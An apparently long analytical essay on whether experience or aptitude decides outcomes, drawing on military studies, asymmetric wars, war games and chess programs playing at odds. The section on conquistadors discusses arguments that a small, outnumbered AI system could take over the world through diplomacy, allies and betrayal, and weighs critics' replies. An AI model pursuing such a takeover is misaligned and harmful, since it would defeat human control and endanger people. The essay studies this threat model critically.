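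Horowitz and colleagues warn against concluding that aptitude no longer matters in an M-1. The Army also put 120 M-1 commanders and drivers through a realistic field exercise and a platoon exercise on networked simulators, and those with higher AFQT scores were more effective in both. Tactical exercises require more than accurate shooting, so a commander's aptitude may still matter even when the tank is easier to aim.

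### Does the advantage of ability fade?

In *The Validity of General Cognitive Ability Predicting Job-Specific Performance* (2024), Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald tested Ericsson's prediction that experience closes the gap between more and less able people, using data on 10,088 people in 31 military occupations. The test amounts to estimating

performance = a + b × ability + c × experience + d × ability × experience.

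The gap between more and less able people narrows over time if d is negative and widens if d is positive, because ability and experience then multiply each other. The average d was close to zero, so the gap stayed about the same. This is evidence against both Ericsson's view and the multiplying model that Vaci and colleagues proposed for chess. Experience still mattered a great deal, and in many jobs, especially in the Navy and Air Force, time in service predicted performance better than ability did.

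Teachout and Pellum (1991) gave Air Force personnel hands-on tests of their jobs, and Kavanagh reproduces the results for 697 people in four specialties. The average scores across the four, with each specialty counting equally, are:

| Months of experience | AFQT categories I to IIIA | AFQT categories IIIB and IV |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 43.0 | 41.6 |
| 13–24 | 49.3 | 46.7 |
| 25–36 | 53.6 | 51.0 |
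| 37 or more | 54.4 | 51.2 |

In all four specialties, low scorers in their second year did better than high scorers in their first. But both groups improved little after their third year, and by then the high scorers had overtaken even the most experienced low scorers. High scorers therefore needed between two and three years to catch up with experienced low scorers.

The numbers are rough, because some of the groups were tiny and Teachout and Pellum compared different people at each stage instead of following the same people. They still conflict with the Patriot results, in which one AFQT category made more difference than a year of experience. Here, a year of experience made more difference than being in the upper rather than the lower half of the aptitude scale. The type of task may explain the conflict. A hands-on test mostly covers procedures that people learn by doing them, while a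 Patriot operator has to decide quickly which of many aircraft to shoot at. Two studies with such different measures are not enough to settle the matter.

Units at the Army's National Training Center in California fight mock battles against a live opposing force. This setting is more adversarial than most of the job tests that Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald used, because the opposing force can respond to what a unit does. Horowitz and colleagues cite an analysis in which higher AFQT scores predicted better performance there among inexperienced soldiers but not among those with at least 20 months of experience, which seems to support Ericsson.

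Another explanation, from Horowitz and colleagues, is that the low scorers who stay in the Army for 20 months may have other strengths. Suppose high aptitude and diligence each add 10 points to a soldier's performance, and recruits are evenly divided among the four combinations. High scorers will average 15 points and low scorers 5. If the Army then discharges everyone who has neither quality, the remaining low scorers will all be diligent and average 10, while high scorers will still average 15, so the gap will halve without anyone having learned anything.

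The services use parts of the AFQT to decide who can enter each occupation, and this selection could distort the Patriot and signal results. If so, those studies probably underestimate the value of aptitude. The same kind of selection made intelligence look harmful among the elite chess children in Oxfordshire.

### What a career is worth

In a 1975 survey that Kavanagh describes, supervisors judged career personnel to be 1.41 to 2.25 times as productive as people in their first term of service, with the largest ratios in technical jobs. A later study of naval aviation squadrons estimated that the most senior enlisted personnel were nine times as productive as the most junior. Kavanagh doubts this figure, partly because the same model implied that adding some groups of personnel would reduce the number of flights.

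Experience helps most with difficult work. Junior Air Force mechanics took about 2.4 times as many hours as senior ones to diagnose faults in ground equipment, counting supervisors' time, but only 1.5 times as many to prevent corrosion, which is mostly cleaning and painting. Horowitz and colleagues accept that the 2.4 figure describes the gap, but not that it proves junior mechanics would improve that much by staying, because weaker mechanics may have left before becoming senior.

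Good training can replace many years on the job. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, developed a 16-week computer course for Navy information technicians, based on the methods of expert human tutors. Its graduates did considerably better on real repair tasks than graduates of the usual 35-week course, and also better than technicians who averaged 9.2 years in the fleet. Horowitz and colleagues consider this some of the most credible evidence in the field because the researchers designed the comparison as an experiment.

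The technicians' result shows that newcomers can beat veterans within months, but it doesn't show that they did it by reasoning. The course gave them other people's experience in concentrated form. It also depended on experts who knew the right answers and on faults that, unlike an enemy's tactics, behaved the same way every time.

### Flying hours and live opponents

Studies of aircrew measure experience in flying hours, which are more precise than years of service. Hammon and Horowitz (1990) studied Marine Corps pilots, whose bombs missed their targets by an average of 83 feet. Each additional 1,000 hours of career flying reduced the miss by about 9 feet when pilots aimed manually. A system that released the bomb automatically reduced the miss by about 65 feet. If each added hour kept helping by the same amount, a pilot would need almost 7,000 more hours to improve that much, and the average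 pilot had only about 1,600.

Recent practice also had a large effect. One extra hour of flying in the previous week improved accuracy by 2.65 feet, about as much as 280 extra hours earlier in a pilot's career. Kavanagh concludes that a pilot with little lifetime experience can reach a high standard by training intensively just before an operation. In a later study of parachute drops from transport aircraft, an hour in a simulator reduced the copilot's error about 15 times as much as an hour of flying. Hammon and Horowitz caution that this ratio may hold only for amounts of simulator time close to those they observed.

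A target on a bombing range does not fight back, but Hammon and Horowitz also studied 1,352 observations from air-combat exercises. The crews flew against highly trained pilots who imitated Soviet tactics. The model predicts the following chances of shooting down an opponent and of being shot down:

| Pilot's career flying hours | Shoots down an opponent | Opponent shoots down the pilot |
|---|---|---|
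| 500 | 35% | 14% |
| 1,500 | 40% | 9% |
| 2,500 | 43% | 7% |
| 4,000 | 49% | 3% |

The least experienced pilots scored about 2.5 kills for each loss, and the most experienced about 16. The ratio improved mostly because experienced pilots lost less often, which fits Wiener's remark that an alert adversary punishes a player's worst moments. Total career hours had more effect than hours in the previous month.

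Selection could account for part of the difference, since the best pilots may stay longest. Kavanagh makes this point about the same researchers' study of aircraft carrier landings. The air-combat model also includes no measure of aptitude, so it cannot show whether an exceptionally able pilot with 500 hours would beat an ordinary one with 4,000. All the pilots in the data had passed flight training, so few of them had low ability.

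In 1969, during the Vietnam War, the U.S. Navy opened its Fighter Weapons School, known as Topgun, where experienced instructors played enemy pilots in mock combat. Before the American bombing halt of 1968, Navy crews had shot down between two and three enemy aircraft for each one they lost in air combat. When heavy fighting resumed in 1972, they shot down about twelve for each loss. The Air Force had made no comparable change to its training, and its ratio remained at about two to one.

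Pilots' general ability probably did not rise much in four years, so it cannot easily explain the Navy's improvement. But the Navy had also worked on its missiles and their maintenance, and it lost so few aircraft in the later period that a handful more losses would have changed the ratio considerably. The Topgun crews also didn't have to learn everything in real combat. Instructors who had studied the enemy could recreate the most dangerous situations several times a day, and a pilot who lost could land, find out why and try again.

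## Wars lost by the stronger side and conquests by newcomers

Mock battles last days or weeks, and no country's future depends on them. In a war, both sides have years to learn and strong reasons to do it. Sometimes the weaker side wins, and sometimes a few hundred newcomers help bring down an empire whose people know the country far better than the newcomers do. People have used both kinds of case as evidence about the value of reasoning and experience.

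### How often the stronger side wins

The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, compiled a list of 197 wars since 1800 in which one side was much stronger than the other. He measured strength by multiplying a side's population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because great powers have commitments elsewhere, and kept the war if the ratio was still at least five to one. In 1965 the United States had 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, while North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 troops. The ratio is

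(194 × 2.5) / (2 × 19 × 0.256) ≈ 50.

Multiplying population by number of soldiers makes the gap look larger than it is. A side with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers already meets the threshold.

Arreguín-Toft's later book of the same title extends the count to 2003. The stronger side won 71.5% of about 200 wars, but its share fell over time:

| Period | Wars | Stronger side won | Weaker side won |
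|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% | 51.2% |

These figures overstate the weaker side's success, because Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars, including the Korean War, as defeats for the stronger side. Weak states that expect to lose also often give in without a war, so the list probably contains a disproportionate number of weak states that had some reason to think they could win.

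The measure of strength ignores training, experience and technology. Arreguín-Toft thinks leaving out technology distorts the overall results only slightly. This is hard to accept for the nineteenth century, when European armies with modern rifles and artillery fought many of their colonial wars against people who had few of either.

### Strategy or resolve

Arreguín-Toft argues that the weaker side wins by choosing a different kind of war. A direct strategy, such as a conventional attack or defence, aims to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, while an indirect strategy aims to destroy the enemy's will. The weaker side usually pursues an indirect strategy through guerrilla warfare, which inflicts losses while avoiding pitched battles. The stronger side does so through what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, for example by killing civilians or putting them in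 concentration camps.

If both sides use the same approach, the stronger one can use its strength and should win quickly. If the approaches differ, the war drags on. Leaders who promised an easy victory then have to escalate or look incompetent, and support at home falls. Guerrillas also keep the larger army from using all its fighters at once, so Lanchester's square law does not apply.

The record fits this account fairly well. The weaker side won 23.2% of the 151 wars in which both sides used the same approach and 63.6% (14 of 22) of those in which they used opposite approaches. But 22 wars is a small number, and if they were a random sample, the true rate for such wars could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 80%. Opposite-approach wars also lasted longer, an average of 4.9 years compared with 2.7 for same-approach wars.

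Classifying the wars took considerable judgement. In 39 of the 173 wars with enough information, the combination of strategies changed over time or differed between parts of the war, but Arreguín-Toft gave each of these wars a single entry. When strategies changed, he used the last combination. This risks confusing cause and effect, since a side may change its strategy because it is already losing. His text classes Vietnam as an opposite-approach war, but his appendix lists it as a same-approach war. Correcting the appendix would slightly strengthen his result. Guerrillas also outlasted the French in Algeria and the Soviets in Afghanistan, but the appendix lists both as same-approach wars, presumably because the French and Soviet armies turned to barbarism.

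Adrien Schu, who reviewed the book for the French Ministry of Defence, points out that weaker sides also became more successful in same-approach wars, winning 7% of them before 1850 and 32% after 1950. A rough calculation supports his objection. Between the first and last periods, opposite-approach wars rose from 5.9% to 22.2% of the total. If the weaker side's chances in each kind of war had stayed constant, this shift would have raised its overall share of wins by about 7 percentage points, but the share actually rose by 39 points. Nationalism, the spread of modern small arms and superpower rivalry might account for some of the rest.

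Arreguín-Toft thinks weaker sides learned from one another. Mao Zedong's guerrilla campaign in China became a model for rebels in Vietnam, Algeria, Cuba and elsewhere, who could use his experience without repeating it. Schu asks why the stronger armies could not learn the same way. Part of Arreguín-Toft's answer is that an army cannot quickly replace its equipment, training and traditions, and the American and Soviet armies had built theirs for a tank war in Europe. But communist rebels in Malaya and the Philippines also followed Mao's method, and they lost.

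Andrew Mack proposed a different explanation in 1975. In Arreguín-Toft's summary, Mack argues that only the weaker side is fighting for survival, so the stronger side's public or elite will tire of the war first. Arreguín-Toft objects that strong states often care intensely about distant wars. Britain, for example, fought two small Boer republics in southern Africa because it thought losing control of the sea route to India would endanger its empire. He also argues that Mack's theory cannot explain why weaker sides now win more often, or why some of these wars end before anyone could tire of them.

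If the stronger side lost because it chose the wrong strategy, a better reasoner or a more experienced commander might have chosen the right one. If it lost because it knew how to win but was unwilling to make the necessary sacrifices, neither would have made much difference, except perhaps by advising against the war.

### What the United States did not know in Vietnam

American strategy in Vietnam was to inflict enough losses that North Vietnam would stop supporting the insurgency in the South, but nobody knew how many that would take. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had been president of the Ford Motor Company and was famous for his command of statistics. But no analysis of casualty figures could show what level of losses would be enough, because the North had not reached it. By 1967 McNamara had concluded that reaching it would require something close to genocide.

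In March 1965, the United States began Rolling Thunder, a bombing campaign meant to make North Vietnam give up. According to Arreguín-Toft, it hardened North Vietnamese resolve, and McNamara's reports put the military value of the destroyed targets at zero. Some American officials learned that the campaign wasn't working long before the government stopped it, just before the presidential election of November 1968.

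North Vietnam learned quickly in the ground war. American troops won most of the large battles of 1965 and 1966. North Vietnamese leaders, who had already won an eight-year war against France, studied these battles and concluded that their regular units would almost always lose unless they had an overwhelming local advantage. They told their troops to get so close to the Americans that artillery and aircraft could not fire without hitting both sides. They also shifted more effort to the guerrilla war in the South.

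The Americans adapted too. The Marines, who had more experience of fighting guerrillas than the Army, stationed platoons in villages alongside local militia and gradually extended the area they patrolled. This protected villagers well but took a long time. The Army relied on artillery and air strikes, which killed many civilians and turned others against it. The Phoenix programme, which hunted down leaders of the Viet Cong, the southern insurgents, was more effective. A later Vietnamese foreign minister admitted that it had wiped out many of the insurgents' bases.

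Arreguín-Toft concludes that American forces had defeated North Vietnam militarily by 1969. The United States still withdrew in 1973 because the public had turned against the war. In a review for the French Ministry of Defence, Schu argues that this concession undermines Arreguín-Toft's theory, since the war was decided by the two sides' willingness to continue and not by their strategies.

Vietnam seems to fit Mack's explanation better, but will and knowledge are hard to separate here because the Americans' worst error was misjudging their opponent's will. If the US government had correctly estimated in 1965 how long the North would fight, it might never have sent an army. France's experience in Vietnam offered some evidence about this.

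### The Soviet war in Afghanistan

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979 to prop up a communist government. Its opponents, the mujahideen, avoided pitched battles and could retreat across the border into Pakistan. After conventional operations failed, the Soviets turned to barbarism and inflicted serious losses on many of the insurgent groups. Arreguín-Toft's theory predicts that the stronger side will win at this point, but the Soviets left in 1989 without winning. Schu notes that Arreguín-Toft accepts the war as a counterexample.

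The Soviet army learned during the war to rely more on special forces and troops landed by helicopter, which suited the mountains better than columns of tanks. In 1986 the United States began supplying the mujahideen with Stinger missiles, which one person can fire from the shoulder, and Soviet pilots responded by flying higher. The mujahideen knew the terrain from long experience, but their advantage against aircraft came from an ally's technology.

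The government the Soviets left behind in Afghanistan survived for three more years and fell in 1992, after Moscow had cut off its aid. This suggests the Soviet position in 1989 was far from military collapse. Unfamiliarity with the country made the war longer and more expensive, but the Soviet leadership also decided it no longer wanted to pay for it.

### The Millennium Challenge exercise

In the summer of 2002 the American military spent $250 million on a war game called Millennium Challenge. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes an experiment that combined live forces with computer simulations and involved more than 13,500 personnel. The American side, Blue, tested new concepts for winning quickly with superior information. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general with 41 years of service, commanded the opposing side, Red, which resembled Iran.

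Blue sent Red an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper attacked first, according to Just Security's 2026 commentary *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran*. He launched cruise missiles from the ground, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives headed for the American ships. To keep his communications from being intercepted, he sent important orders by courier and directed aircraft on the ground with lights instead of radio. By Just Security's count, the attack sank sixteen warships, including an aircraft carrier.

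The exercise's controllers reduced the number of ships destroyed to four, none of them a major warship, according to Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience had assessed the original damage, but Van Riper says the controllers worked backward from the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to continue. The simulation had contained an error in Red's favour, which prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched by aircraft, but when the officer corrected for it, only one more ship survived.

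Van Riper lists many other restrictions on Red. Under one version of the rules, only Blue could start fighting on land at night. The game was set in 2007, but Blue used interceptor missiles that were not due to enter service until 2008. From 29 July, the exercise director sent instructions directly to Red's chief of staff, and Van Riper no longer made the important decisions.

General William Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, defended the exercise at a Pentagon briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said it was an experiment to test concepts, and that the opposing force could think freely but had limits on what it could do. Live troops were available only briefly, so the controllers could not let one attack end the exercise. Kernan recommended only two of the four main concepts for further approval, which counts against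 the charge that the command had decided everything beforehand.

Kernan's reasons explain why the controllers refloated the fleet, but Blue's later success isn't evidence that it could beat an opponent who adapts, because it didn't face one after 29 July. *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015) reports that people who teach wargaming use the exercise as an example of how not to run a war game. Anderson was on the red team, so he is not a neutral judge.

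Red's attack is also flawed evidence. The controllers had placed Blue's fleet in the Gulf before play began, which stopped Red from mining its route but put the ships within Red's reach. Nobody reran the opening to see how Blue would do once it knew the tactic. Van Riper was no newcomer, since he had spent his career in the armed forces he was fighting and knew how they would behave. His success supports the view that experience and cunning can beat better technology, but not that reasoning can win without experience.

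Just Security argues that the war the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 vindicated his approach. Iran had authorised 31 provincial commands to launch attacks on their own, so they kept fighting after strikes killed the country's supreme leader. At sea, however, the war did not follow the exercise. In June, James Jackson reported in the Center for International Maritime Security's *Iran War Series* (2026) that American ships had intercepted nearly all the missiles, drones and small boats Iran sent against them.

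Iran had nevertheless closed the Strait of Hormuz on 4 March, and three months later commercial traffic was less than a tenth of its earlier level. Jackson explains that insurers care less about the 99 missiles a navy stops than about the one that might get through. Iran was using an indirect strategy in Arreguín-Toft's sense. The Modern War Institute's *The Hidden Systems of Modern War* concludes that a weaker country need not defeat Western forces if it can cause enough economic and political pain.

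The Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy* notes that American planning for a war with Iran had always included the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. The government did not act on this knowledge, according to the title of The Philadelphia Inquirer's *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump* (2026). An organisation can have decades of relevant experience that the person making the decision ignores.

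### The Gulf War of 1991

In the 1991 Gulf War, the more experienced army lost badly. Iraq had fought Iran from 1980 to 1988, while few of the American soldiers it faced had ever been in a large battle. The American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait after about five weeks of bombing and a hundred hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, although many analysts had expected thousands of American deaths.

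In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that technology was at most half the reason for the low American losses in the 1991 Gulf War. American Marines with older tanks and lightly armoured vehicles also had very few losses. Biddle pointed to Iraqi mistakes as well. At the battle of 73 Easting, for example, Iraq's Republican Guard piled loose sand around its vehicles, which revealed their positions without stopping American shells. It also posted too few sentries to warn of an attack. Advanced weapons made such mistakes far more deadly than they would have been in earlier wars. Computer simulations of the battle suggested that American losses would have been much higher if the Iraqis had avoided these mistakes, even if the Americans had used the same technology.

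In *Military Power* (2004), Biddle extended the argument to other wars and concluded that how armies use their forces matters more than how many soldiers they have or how advanced their weapons are. The skills involved include staying under cover, spreading out, and moving while other units keep the enemy from shooting. Armies worked out much of this during the First World War, with enormous loss of life. Most of the skill that Biddle ranks above numbers and equipment is therefore other people's accumulated experience.

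Iraq's experience came largely from defending fixed positions against infantry, which prepared it poorly for a fast armoured attack by an enemy that controlled the air. Many American units had practised this kind of battle against a live opposing force at the National Training Center. The war shows that good training can beat years of the wrong experience. It is little evidence about reasoning, because the Americans did not have to work out how to fight after they arrived.

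### Small forces in unfamiliar empires

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, published by AI Impacts, offers three counterexamples to the argument that an AI system could not take over the world unless it first became more powerful than everyone else combined.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, a city of more than 200,000 people, and took the emperor hostage. In the summer of 1520, the inhabitants rebelled and he had to fight his way out, with heavy losses. He returned the next year with a much larger army and conquered the city. Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor at their first meeting and later took the capital, Cuzco. Spain did not completely control Inca territory until 1572.

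The third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. He set out to control trade in the Indian Ocean by capturing its most important ports. Kokotajlo says that he had completed the plan by 1513, but Albuquerque failed to take Aden that year and did not secure Hormuz until 1515. He still captured several major ports, and some of his opponents had more cannons than he did.

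Kokotajlo thinks that technology explains only part of these victories. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and left, even though they would have known the country much better than the Spaniards did. He attributes the rest to strategy and diplomacy. The invaders made ambitious plans, found allies, and judged well when they could get away with breaking their word. Their opponents often misjudged them, most disastrously when the Inca emperor let Pizarro's men get close to him.

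### Disease, allies and earlier conquests

Critics of the post, including Matthew Barnett, replied that disease was the main cause. Smallpox had reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did. It killed the emperor and his heir, and two of the emperor's other sons then fought a civil war over the succession. In Mexico, smallpox struck in 1520 and killed many Aztec soldiers and leaders before the final siege. The critics add that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas. Africans already had immunity to the diseases Europeans carried.

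Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but he withdrew this concession after reading three history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion had not changed. Albuquerque's victories support him best, because no epidemic helped the Portuguese. Cortés also captured the Aztec emperor before smallpox arrived, but this did not give him lasting control of the city, and the epidemic had struck by the time he returned to conquer it. Disease probably mattered a great deal in both American cases but was not enough to explain either.

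Local allies are a stronger reason to doubt that a tiny force defeated an empire. At the final siege of Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards made up about 1% of his army. The defenders numbered between 80,000 and 300,000. Many of Cortés's allies had fought the Aztecs for years and brought knowledge of the enemy, much as Newton's informers did when he pursued Chaloner. The siege was partly a war between local powers, with the Spaniards supplying horses, steel, cannons and a leader whom rival cities would follow.

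Kokotajlo still has an important point. Any ambitious local ruler could have assembled the allies, but Cortés did, and the Spaniards later broke their treaties and ruled the allies too. A newcomer can apparently make up for a huge disadvantage in numbers through diplomacy, so counting only the troops it arrives with will underestimate the danger.

It is less clear that the newcomers did this by reasoning. Kokotajlo himself suggests in his AI Impacts post that they owed their cunning to experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent most of a century taking ports and building forts around Africa. Cortés had lived in the Caribbean for about fifteen years and helped conquer Cuba. Pizarro had been in the Americas for more than twenty years, had explored the coast toward Peru twice, and could copy Cortés's capture of an emperor. So the newcomers had long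 experience of invasion, though not of the places they were invading. The Aztecs and Incas had conquered their neighbours but had never dealt with an enemy from across the ocean.

Kokotajlo accepts that an AI system would have no experience of taking over the world, but suggests that "perhaps an intelligence advantage would give it the same benefits". His three cases cannot test this, because the side with the relevant experience won each time. They do show that experience can carry over to an unfamiliar country and a new opponent if the task is similar enough.

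The Incas also learned how to fight the Spaniards. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements. But by then the Spaniards held the capital, Cuzco, and had many local supporters. Manco could not retake the city, and his followers gradually gave up. An early surprise can therefore be decisive even if the opponent would have worked out a defence within a few years.

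### Comparing the cases

In every one of these wars, the two sides differed in several ways at once:

| War | Winner | Relevant experience | Technology | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | North Vietnam | The North had already fought France | United States ahead | The North was willing to bear far greater losses |
| Afghanistan, 1979–1989 | Mujahideen | Mujahideen knew the country | Soviets ahead, by less after 1986 | Foreign aid; refuge in Pakistan |
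| Gulf War | American-led coalition | Iraq had more combat, the coalition better training | Coalition ahead | Coalition controlled the air |
| Mexico | Cortés and his allies | Spaniards knew conquest, their allies knew the enemy | Spaniards ahead | Smallpox; hostility to Aztec rule |

None of the studies measured the commanders' general reasoning. Historians can judge it from what commanders did, but this is nearly circular, since a bold plan looks brilliant or reckless depending on whether it worked. McNamara is a partial exception because he was known for his analytical ability before the war, but one man's reputation is weak evidence, especially when others shared the decisions.

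Comparing similar expeditions removes some of these differences. Kokotajlo denies that he picked a few successes from a long list of failures, but there were notable failures. The governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés, who defeated him in 1520. In 1528, Narváez led about 300 men into the interior of Florida, and only four of them are known to have made it back to Spanish territory.

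Hernando de Soto, who had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru, landed in Florida in 1539 with more than 600 men. His weapons were similar to those Cortés had in 1519, and he had more experience of conquest than Cortés had then. He spent three years marching through what is now the southeastern United States, took local chiefs hostage as Pizarro had taken the Inca emperor, and died beside the Mississippi without conquering anything. Because no single ruler controlled the region, he could not gain command of it by taking a ruler hostage.

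## Chess and Go programs against strong humans

Unlike wars, ordinary games of chess all start from the same position. Players can change that position on purpose to see how large a disadvantage a stronger opponent can overcome. For more than twenty years, chess programs have been so much better than people that matches on equal terms hold little interest. Whether their victories are evidence about reasoning depends on how the programs became so strong.

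### Millions of practice games

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) when given only the rules and no human games (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). For each position, its neural network assigns a probability to each possible move and estimates the result of the game. A search uses these numbers to look further ahead along the most promising lines.

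AlphaZero trained by playing against itself, choosing moves with a search guided by a neural network. Training then adjusted the network so that its move probabilities better matched the search's choices and its estimates of the outcome better matched the actual results. The improved network made the search better in the next games.

| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Time to overtake an earlier champion program |
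|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Under 2 hours (Elmo) |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) |

AlphaZero trained at chess for nine hours, during which 5,000 specialised chips played about 1,400 games per second. A person who played ten games a day for sixty years would finish about 219,000 games, so AlphaZero had the equivalent of 200 such lifetimes of experience. It had probably played about 19 million games by the time it overtook Stockfish.

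In a 100-game match, the fully trained AlphaZero beat Stockfish 28 times, drew 72 games and lost none, a lead of about 100 Elo points. Stockfish examined 70 million positions per second and AlphaZero only 80,000, so AlphaZero won by judging positions better. It learned that judgement from practice, much as human masters learn patterns of pieces, so it replaced human experience with simulated experience rather than with reasoning alone.

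What AlphaZero learned in one game also did not carry over to the others. Silver and colleagues used the same general learning method for chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each, starting from random play. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### An amateur against Stockfish

Odds games measure a difference in skill by how much material the stronger player gives up. The physicist titotal describes in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* how he played Stockfish 14 with various pieces removed from the program's side. He estimates his rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at 3549, which would give him about a one in 1.3 million chance of winning an even game.

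He won nine of ten games when Stockfish started without its queen and two of four when it started without its bishops. When it lacked only a rook, he lost about 20 games before his first draw and played about 30 more before his first win. He exchanged pieces whenever he could. A queen is usually counted as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, so he began the queen-odds games with 39 points against 30. Exchanging all the bishops and knights leaves 27 against 18, which raises his lead from 30% to 50% and leaves the program fewer pieces to set traps with.

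titotal was responding to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared people fighting a superior AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. Miles concluded that you cannot expect to win. titotal replies that you can if you have an extra queen, and that some disadvantages are too large for any amount of intelligence. He accepts that secrets, new technology and betrayal help the more intelligent side in the real world and are absent from chess.

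A player also needs some skill to benefit from an extra piece. As a child, titotal often lost to his father despite having an extra queen. He quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points to an International Master, the title below grandmaster, but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old.

Stockfish was the wrong program to test, because its developers did not design it to play with missing pieces. This weakens the experiment more than the small number of games does.

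### When more calculation makes a program worse

A chess program normally searches for the move that works best against the strongest replies. If it starts without a queen, every move loses against those replies, so it has little reason to prefer a trap that a person would probably fall into. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured the effect with Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer-built program based on AlphaZero's design. Leela played without its queen against a fixed opponent and won the following percentages of games:

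| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search that expects mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, Leela played better as it searched longer, but only up to a point. Beyond that it got worse, because its assumptions about the opponent were wrong. A short search finds a trap but may miss the opponent's way out. A longer search finds the way out and rejects the trap, even though the opponent might never have seen the escape. Joshi's version searches only briefly to predict the opponent's replies but keeps searching to improve its own moves. It gained about 150 Elo points against people online.

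Leela also needed practice at playing with missing pieces. When its developers removed both bishops, the ordinary network "seemed to hallucinate them back into existence" and neglected the weaknesses their absence left among its pawns, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024). The developers therefore trained new networks on games in which Leela started a piece down against a network that imitates human players.

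Kaufman, who runs the odds programs on his home computers, reports in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that training each network took between 100,000 and 500,000 games. The new networks started from strong existing ones, and he estimates that training from scratch would have taken millions of games. Experience of ordinary chess therefore greatly reduced the practice the networks needed at the odds game, but did not eliminate it.

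The developer Marcogio9 (2024) reports in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* that the first specialised network, playing without a knight, won 14, drew 2 and lost 2 of 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Each player had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move. The best earlier result under these conditions came from another program, Komodo Dragon, which won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 against grandmasters. If the human opponents were equally strong, the improvement is worth about 400 Elo points.

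Practice can't explain the whole improvement, since the two programs differ in other ways. But Kaufman also found that the specialised networks were much stronger than ordinary Leela networks whose settings the developers had adjusted for odds play. So a program already far better than any person at chess improved greatly by practising a slightly different version of the game.

### Thirty-one games without a rook

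On 29 November 2025, Leela played 19 people at a chess club in Jerusalem, starting most games without one of its rooks. Each person had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, and could earn prize money for a win or a draw. Leela played at blitz speed, with up to twelve games at once on a single home computer. It won 18 of the 31 games it started without a rook, drew 8 and lost 5, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*.

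Leela scored 22 points from 31 games, or 71%, against opponents with an average rating of 2166. The Elo formula predicts that score for a player rated 155 points above the opposition, so Leela performed at 2321. With so few games, luck could have shifted this figure by more than 100 points in either direction. The true figure may also be higher because most of the opponents were aged 12 to 23, and young players often improve faster than their ratings.

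Leela did better against stronger players, with a performance rating of 2417 against the nine who held titles. It is configured for an opponent strong enough to make the game even, so it allows an early draw by repetition if the opening goes well for the human. Only the weaker players accepted these draws.

The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a person now needs a rating of about 2400 to break even against its program in a long game with an extra rook, and about 2600 with an extra knight. The best programs have ratings of 3500 or more in even games, so playing without a rook lowers their strength by more than 1,000 points. This figure is rough because programs and people seldom play each other and their ratings are hard to compare.

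No human player in Jerusalem won with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by how closely their moves matched Stockfish's assessments, and some lost with over 90%. Leela kept positions complicated until its opponent overlooked something. One serious mistake usually made the game close, and small mistakes were then enough to lose it.

Time limits make a large difference. In blitz games with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move, Leela won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 at rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50, for a performance rating of 2909, almost 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, lost his match 9.5 to 4.5 despite the extra rook (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*).

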